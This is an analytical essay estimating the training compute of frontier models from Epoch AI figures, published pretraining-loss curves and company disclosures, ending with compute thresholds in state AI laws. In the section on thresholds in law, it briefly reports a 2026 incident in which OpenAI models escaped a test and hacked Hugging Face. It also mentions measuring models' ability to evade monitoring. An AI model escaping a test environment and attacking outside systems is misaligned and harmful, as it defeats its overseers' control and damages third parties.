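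| Starting point | Total if 16-bit (FLOP) | Total if 8-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| $450 million | 3.2 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for three months | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |

All of these are at least twice the figure on the list, and the largest are nine times as high. They are close to or above the tenfold increase one would expect from the model's name.

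The higher range is more likely. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the list's figure for GPT-4.5, in 19 days, which would be a very short run for a model intended to be GPT-5. Epoch AI's explanation of its Claude Opus 4 estimate also suggests that this figure is too low. It mentions GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 together as "next-generation" models of perhaps comparable scale, yet the list gives Grok-3 seven times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

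The benchmark method could easily have given a wrong estimate for GPT-4.5, because the model is probably larger than any Epoch AI fitted its curves to, and its high scores fall where those curves flatten at the top.

GPT-4.5 may also have gained less from its compute. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion among the model's developers, describes a project built around learning more from limited new data. If OpenAI had too little new text for its computing power, the model's scores would have risen less than a curve fitted to smaller models predicts.

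The two figures could just be reconciled, because the 90% interval for the method's error extends to a factor of 5.0, which would raise 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26. The higher figures are also uncertain, since each depends on a guess about the cost or the hardware.

### How firmly GPT-5 ranks below GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch assumes a base model of a certain size and adds RL compute equal to between 10% and 200% of pretraining compute. The lower bound is half the share that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and the upper bound is twice the share that xAI would have used for Grok 4 if its phrase "pretraining scale" is taken literally.

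If RL compute was 45% of pretraining compute, the midpoint between 10% and 200% on a logarithmic scale, then a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP implies roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining the assumed base model. That is close to the estimate for GPT-4o. Keeping that pretraining figure and varying RL from 10% to 200% gives totals from 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI wrote that GPT-4.5 "very likely used more training compute than GPT-5", because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Confidence in that ranking depends on which compute figure for GPT-4.5 is right. The table shows how much RL compute GPT-5 would have needed to match GPT-4.5's training compute, assuming GPT-5's pretraining used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

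| GPT-4.5's total (FLOP) | RL needed for GPT-5 to match it |
|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.8 times pretraining |
| 1.4 × 10^26 | 3 times pretraining |
| 3.2 × 10^26 | 8 times pretraining |

If the mid-2025 list is right about GPT-4.5, either model is almost equally likely to have used more training compute, since an RL stage of 80% is well within the assumed range. If GPT-4.5 used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP or more, GPT-5 could match it only with an RL stage larger than Epoch AI thought plausible or a much larger base model. The ranking of GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 is therefore about as well supported as the higher GPT-4.5 estimates, for which the evidence is fairly good.

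It applies only to the final training runs. OpenAI was spending more on experiments by 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. If OpenAI used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training text, including that model's training compute could reverse the order.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki provided better evidence about OpenAI's base models in November 2026, when he published a chart of their pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards, and he thought this was urgent enough to justify giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

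The calculation is simple, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. The model reads a text it has not seen before, and at each point it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave the n correct tokens. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct tokens a typical probability (geometric mean) of e^−0.904, or 40.5%.

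OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own private code. According to *GPT 4.5*, Glenn Lockwood's notes on the developers' discussion of that model, a test text that resembles the training data rewards memorisation, and OpenAI's staff know that their internal code is not publicly available. They considered it their best test of this kind and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

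*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives several of the values, as well as scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The typical probabilities are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
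| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | not published |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the larger of the two models OpenAI presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the one it recommends for the hardest projects.

Loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because it describes the base model before that stage begins. The capability score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower, because OpenAI never released a reasoning version of it. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue against a safety limit based on loss alone, which would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

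In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, with only the larger GPT-4.5 standing out. He says improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 then reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 reached a far lower one.

Some of the flatness could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the newer tokenizer fits more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and GPT-4o would look worse than it should compared with GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but cannot rule out. OpenAI also concedes that its sample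 of test code is small.

### Why a lower loss does not reveal compute

OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka would have liked to see training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead, and without that information nobody can read the compute off the chart. A simplified scaling law shows why:

L = E + A × (k × C)^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the pretraining compute. E is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute can get below, A and b are constants fitted to data, and k is the efficiency of the training recipe relative to an earlier one. The product k × C is often called effective compute. A tenfold increase in C lowers the loss as much as a tenfold improvement in k, so a measured loss can determine at most their product, not k or C separately.

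Training efficiency has improved a great deal. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of openly published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9x a year. Their training runs used a few million times less compute than GPT-4's, and OpenAI's private methods may have improved faster or slower.

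Magic, an AI start-up, reports a much larger gap in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which compares its pretraining recipe with leading open models. Magic measures loss in bits per byte of text, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. On unseen mathematics problems, its run at about 10^23 FLOP reached 0.647, better than the 0.678 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model. Magic calculates that DeepSeek used 127 times as much compute as Magic's recipe would need to reach the same loss, and that the ratio for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is 15. Magic measured its own product on one kind of text, but even the smaller ratio is greater than the gap in dispute over GPT-4.5.

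The choice of training data is a particular problem for OpenAI's curve because the test text is all code. Training on a larger share of code lowers the loss on code without using more compute, though it may make the model worse at other subjects. Raschka cites the decision about how much code to include as an example of the dull work that still improves pretraining. Patel and Han avoided the problem by comparing benchmark scores instead of loss, but their results were noisier.

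According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that developers could make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the weight adjustments shrink towards the end of training.

An increase in loss from one model to the next is better evidence about pretraining compute than a decrease, because a company's methods seldom get less efficient. If a later base model predicts text worse than an earlier one, it most likely had less pretraining compute. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-4.5 and had a higher loss. This supports Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI built the GPT-5 generation on a smaller base model, and it leaves a very large RL stage as the main way GPT-5 could have used more training compute than GPT-4.5.

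### METR's analysis of the break

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the curve two days after OpenAI published it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than five years at the old rate, compared with nine months at the new one.

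The exact ratio is uncertain because OpenAI's chart has only 13 models, and the second line depends on the handful released since the break. METR has since described the acceleration as four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR has also noted that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though less distinctly than OpenAI's.

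Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index accelerated at the time of this break, although better base models should normally lead to better scores. In a research note on 5 December 2026, which had less review than METR's reports, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning steps. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while both indices let it write as much as it needs. Techkoll summarises the argument as saying that the balance between predicting single tokens and using long outputs has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

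That would fit the history in the table. OpenAI's gains up to 2025 came largely from reasoning training, which raises benchmark scores without lowering the loss. If better pretraining then became the main source of progress, the loss would suddenly start to fall while the indices kept rising at about the same pace. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that METR overlooked the obvious cause of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it produced a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which left time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed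 its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had for a series of larger runs.

The dates match well, though gw does not claim proof. If gw is right, efficiency and compute both rose in 2026, and the loss curve cannot show how much each contributed.

### Testing the GPT-6 prediction

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It based this on RL compute growing roughly tenfold every four months. At that rate, an RL stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute reaches 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Tripling RL compute at that point doubles the compute of the whole run. Epoch AI concluded that such growth could not last much more than a year, and that developers would return to larger runs overall.

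OpenAI was also adding hardware. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised well over a million GPUs by the end of 2025, although Epoch AI suspected that figure included older chips. The company was opening its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in stages.

New chips also made larger models more practical to run. The participant in *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* who calculated GPT-4.5's compute noted that eight-chip Nvidia B200 servers suit long reasoning on models of 1–3 trillion parameters, while a single GB200 rack can hold a model with 7 trillion.

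Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good training text or of RL tasks might limit training more than it expected, and that "training compute" was getting harder to define.

The loss curve allows a rough test. GPT-6.2 Astra, used here to represent its generation, has a loss 13% lower than GPT-4.5's. In Magic's series of runs, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 9% to 16%. If OpenAI's models behaved similarly, GPT-6.2 had 6 to 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5.

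Part of that increase must come from better efficiency. Patel and Han's experiments imply that efficiency improves 1.9x a year, which would have given OpenAI a gain of about 3x in the 21 months between the two releases. Dividing by three leaves GPT-6.2 with 2 to 9 times GPT-4.5's actual pretraining compute. That is 1.3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, excluding RL, depending on which GPT-4.5 figure is right.

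This is too crude to count as an estimate. Magic's figures are for mathematics problems and much smaller runs, and the same conversion gives a result for GPT-4.5 that is hard to interpret. GPT-4.5's loss is only 3% below GPT-4o's, which would correspond to 1.5 to 2 times the effective compute. That agrees with Epoch AI's list, which gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.7 times its figure for GPT-4o. But a far larger run would have produced the same loss if it had gone badly or had less code in its training data, and gw's account of OpenAI's two years of trouble with pretraining makes a disappointing large run quite plausible.

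Epoch AI's prediction has probably come true, though the loss curve alone cannot confirm it. For the prediction to be wrong, OpenAI would have had to improve its efficiency at least 6-fold, and perhaps 28-fold, in under two years. This is possible, since Magic's comparison with DeepSeek shows that training recipes can differ in efficiency by this much. But OpenAI would also have had to leave most of its new hardware out of its most important runs, just after a long struggle to scale them up.

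## Claude: outside estimates and Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

Anthropic trains Claude in several sizes, which from smallest to largest are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and a class added in 2026 under the names Mythos and Fable. The company has not published the training compute of any individual model, but in December 2026 it gave an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the models it had released that year. That limit is a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and lower than many outsiders had assumed.

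### Estimates before the disclosure

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models includes five versions of Claude:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | benchmark scores | low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | benchmark scores | low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | remarks about cost | low-precision |
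| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | assumed growth from 3.5 Sonnet | speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | comparison with other models | speculative |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that its training involved no larger or more expensive model. The second claim rules out distillation from a larger Claude model, so 3.5 Sonnet's total isn't missing the compute used to train a teacher model.

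Willison (2025) reproduces a similar remark about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic made to the writer Ethan Mollick. Anthropic added that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. The two statements are consistent, because at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation in 16-bit, $10 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A budget of $20–50 million therefore pays for 1.4–3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and reaching 10^26 would have cost about $140 million.

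The figure for Claude Opus 4 rests on much less evidence. Besides the loose comparison with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, Epoch AI reasoned only that 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP and that Opus 4, a larger model, almost certainly took more. The listed figure is in the upper part of the estimated range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Opus 4 and Grok-3 are the only models on the list with estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

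### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses in reply to Pachocki. He and fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish, who posted on X, both said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many used considerably less. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this had a competitive downside but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

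The limit covers post-training as well as pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed this in a follow-up post. Without that clarification, the statement would have meant little, because an enormous RL stage could have followed a modest pretraining run.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is not large by the hardware standards of 2026. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, it takes about 70 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 32,000 H100s for three months or the original 100,000 chips of xAI's Colossus for about a month.

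The word "most" allows exceptions, which Anthropic has not named. The largest models are the most likely exceptions, so Mythos and Fable could be well above 10^26 FLOP without contradicting anything Kaplan or McCandlish wrote. The statement also does not cover models that Anthropic has trained but not released.

Anthropic's disclosure does not cover Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, either, but it makes Epoch AI's figure for that model look high. Vladimir Nesov, the commentator who estimated Grok 4's compute, infers that some later Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, Opus 4 most likely did too, which would put its true figure in the lower half of Epoch AI's range. The exception would be if Anthropic made its training runs smaller after Opus 4, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

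Distillation could also keep some totals low. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by continuing an earlier model's pretraining using the base model of Mythos 5. If he is right, and Anthropic counts only Opus 4.8's own training, Opus 4.8 could be under the limit even though some of its ability came from a model above it.

### Revising an estimate for Opus 4.x

Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4.x models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A limit of 10^26 FLOP meant that at least one of his assumptions was wrong, but it did not show which one. His revision, in a reply to backslashN, changes several of them.

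The original guess had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The standard formula gives:

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, because a developer who wants the best model for a given amount of compute trains a larger model on proportionally more text. Halving both the parameters and the training tokens cuts the compute to a quarter, which is enough to meet the limit.

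That change alone causes trouble elsewhere, because Nesov's estimate of model size also has to fit what Anthropic earns from serving the model to customers. The chip time needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters divided by utilisation. Here utilisation describes the chips that answer customers' requests, not those that train the model, and Nesov had assumed 0.6–0.7. If the model is half the size but costs as much to serve, the chips must be running half as efficiently, at about 0.3. Nesov settled on a mixture:

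| | Original guess | Only the model shrinks | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 325 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 39 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 0.6–0.7 | about 0.3 | about 0.4 |
| Number format in training | FP8 | not specified | BF16 |
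| Equivalent cluster | 50,000 H100s | not specified | 25,000 H100s |

The last two rows show the same reduction in terms of hardware. BF16 arithmetic runs at half the speed of FP8, and the cluster is half as large, so a run of the same length performs a quarter of the operations. At 40% utilisation, both versions take about three months. Nesov had assumed FP8 because Nvidia's coming Rubin chips run it 4.4 times as fast as BF16, rather than the usual twice as fast.

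Many other combinations would fit equally well. A model that kept all 650 billion active parameters but trained on 30 tokens per parameter would also take 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The disclosure limits the product of parameters and tokens, and Nesov's preference for 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter is a judgement about what is plausible.

The revised guess also covers only pretraining, while Anthropic's limit covers all training. The difference between them leaves 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for post-training, or 37% of the pretraining compute, which is fairly little for a model that owes much of its skill to RL. If Anthropic used more than that on RL, pretraining must have used less compute than the revised guess.

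### Mythos and Fable

Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.5 may have too. As a working figure, he supposes that Fable 5, the first Fable model, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

Guesses about the size of Mythos also suggest that training it took more than 10^26 FLOP. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* suggested about 10 trillion total parameters and perhaps 800 billion active ones, assuming Anthropic designed the model for Google's seventh-generation TPUs, which come in groups of up to 9,216 chips. At 60 tokens per active parameter, pretraining such a model would take 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Staying under 10^26 FLOP would require training it on fewer than 21 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Meta used for the far smaller Llama 4 Maverick.

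But this kind of reasoning led outsiders to overestimate Claude before. It assumes that the developer built the largest model its hardware could handle well. Another forum discussion, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, includes a calculation that a gigawatt of computing power would suit a model with about 3 trillion active parameters. Pretraining that model on 60 tokens per parameter would take 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, over 30 times the limit Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models.

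Nesov has also lowered his estimate for the next generation. He had expected a frontier model of 2027 to use 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8, but now guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit for Anthropic's first model larger than Fable. That run has not begun. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on securing its model weights, according to 机器之心.

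### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan's charts go back to the first Claude and include three models that Anthropic had not released by early December. 机器之心 gives these values, with scores on the same capability index as for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
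| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | late 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
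| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out, so Anthropic's much lower losses do not show that its models are better at predicting text. The capability scores are not quite comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in publicly available configurations.

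Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to November's internal model, or 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. About half of this later drop is in models the public cannot use, and the decline among released models is less steep.

The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, which suggests that Anthropic built them on one base model or on very similar ones. Epoch AI's estimates for 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet are also nearly equal, although both estimates are so rough that the agreement is partly luck. The 10.5-point rise in capability between 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet must then have come mostly from post-training.

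The conversion from loss to compute used for GPT-6.2 also provides a crude check on Mythos Preview. Its loss is about 10% below 3.5 Sonnet's, which corresponds to 4 to 15 times the effective compute. Better data and methods would account for a factor of 3.2 over the 22 months between the two models. That implies Mythos used 1.3 to 4.5 times 3.5 Sonnet's actual pretraining compute, or about 5 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This range includes the 10^26 limit, so the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether Mythos is above or below it.

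### Algorithmic progress in place of compute

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, so much that total training compute is a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than its pretraining loss. Algorithmic progress here means anything that produces a better model from the same number of operations, such as improved architectures, data and training methods. In 2024, by contrast, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale.

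Opus 5.5 is the best evidence for it in the loss curve. The model belongs to a smaller class than Fable 5.1 and came out a month later, yet has a lower loss. Nesov takes this as a sign that Anthropic had found improvements worth perhaps a threefold increase in compute, but too late to use them in the first Fable models. Distillation or training a smaller model for longer could also have produced the result.

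Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, even when the models were tested on different benchmarks. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP one year needs only 10^26 the next. At the 1.9x a year that Patel and Han found, the same saving would take 2.8 years. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues compared the abilities of finished models, which include gains from post-training, while Patel and Han studied the pretraining of very small models.

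Any such comparison also depends on which earlier model is the starting point. A 2026 Claude model that beats Grok 4 with less than 10^26 FLOP has used at most a quarter to a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute. But xAI may have trained Grok 4 inefficiently, in which case some of the apparent progress is a difference in efficiency between the two companies.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar amount only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist thinks the later arrival of large-scale reasoning training would explain this without a new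 cause, such as AI agents speeding up Anthropic's research. If so, part of what Kaplan describes is a large, one-time step for each company and a poor basis for extrapolation.

The two causes are not separate, because some algorithmic improvements also depend on scale. In the formula for effective compute, k × C, the efficiency k can therefore grow with the compute C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Using the Transformer was equivalent to having about 6 times more compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 28 times more in runs of 10^17. The researchers extrapolated the advantage to about 91 times at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. A developer who had adopted the Transformer without larger runs would have gained much less from it.

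Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and runs do not grow enough in that time to distort the result. The effect matters even less for Anthropic, because a run just under 10^26 FLOP is five times the size of GPT-4's, large enough to benefit from most methods that only work at scale.

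Kaplan goes further and suggests that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. McCandlish likewise expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if runs hardly grow. But rivals improve their algorithms too. If a competitor's runs grow fivefold a year and Anthropic's stay the same size, Anthropic needs an efficiency lead that also grows fivefold a year to keep level, reaching 25-fold after two years. Maintaining such a lead over well-funded rivals would be very hard, since researchers change jobs and ideas spread.

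Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Much of the reduction in compute for the final run therefore comes from using compute elsewhere. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of overall AI progress to algorithms, and lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs to developing them. Anthropic's total computing power is still growing faster than the world's, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. How the company allocates that compute is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with AI's share of the research work and how well the company oversees its agents.

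### The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models they regulate. Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26 FLOP, a definition based on compute alone misses many of the models such laws were meant to cover.

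McCandlish gives the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but after the attack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the incident, and its author, Scott Wiener, calls that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish attributes the gap to reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If that was the reason, OpenAI too had models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP that were capable of a serious attack.

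Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, the figure at which the EU's AI Act already presumes systemic risk. All five Claude models on Epoch AI's list would be above 10^25, and only Opus 4 would be above 10^26. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, which would give it more capable models between the two thresholds, but he acknowledges he cannot see their data. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers this result reasonable.

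How long a 10^25 FLOP threshold would remain useful depends on the same disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in about 15 months developers could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that now takes 10^26. At 1.9x a year, reaching that point would take more than three and a half years.

Lowering the threshold also conflicts with earlier advice. Epoch AI warned that regulators who rely on compute would have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. As compute grows, more models exceed a fixed threshold each year, but better algorithms also let more dangerous models stay below it. Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would keep the number of regulated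 companies manageable but would not cover a small company with a very efficient model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, expects California's decisions on these points to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Kaplan would not replace the compute threshold with a limit on pretraining loss. He argues that such a limit would miss the gains from RL and push developers towards small base models with very intensive RL, which may be riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's view that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. These measures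 are harder to write into law than a compute threshold, and most are available only after training.

The disclosure has also unsettled people who study international agreements to slow AI development. Many proposals rely on monitoring large clusters, because chips are easier to track than algorithmic ideas. backslashN cites one called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them was monitored. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller and less visible clusters may be enough to train them. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

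Nesov is less worried because the risk depends on the compute needed for the dangerous capabilities, not for a typical Claude release. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a covert project using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Such a run would take tens of thousands of H100s several months, which would be hard to hide. A 10^25 FLOP run, by contrast, would take about 3,200 H100s three months.

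## Gemini: the least documented frontier models

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it designs itself, called tensor processing units (TPUs), so outsiders lack many of the clues they use for other companies. Google had never sold TPUs when it trained the first Gemini models, so those chips have no purchase price to work from. It also spreads large runs over several sites, so outsiders can't count the chips in a single cluster, as they could for Grok. Google hasn't given an upper limit, as Anthropic has. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has numbers for only two Gemini models.

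| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | benchmark scores |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2025 | probably above 10^25 | comparison with 1.5 Pro, and Google's resources |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | probably above 10^25 | comparison with 1.5 Pro, and Google's resources |

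### Rebuilding the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), says Ultra was trained on a large fleet of TPUv4 chips in multiple data centres. The chips come in "SuperPods" of 4,096. Google doesn't give the number of SuperPods or the length of the run, and the model card lists compute as "Not reported".

Epoch AI's database, in the table *Compute-intensive models*, has 57,000 chips for the run. That matches 14 SuperPods, a number attributed to SemiAnalysis. The Information reported a higher figure, 77,000 chips amassed for the Gemini effort. A TPUv4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the totals are:

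| Length of run | 57,000 chips (FLOP) | 77,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 4.9 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 120 days | 6.5 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
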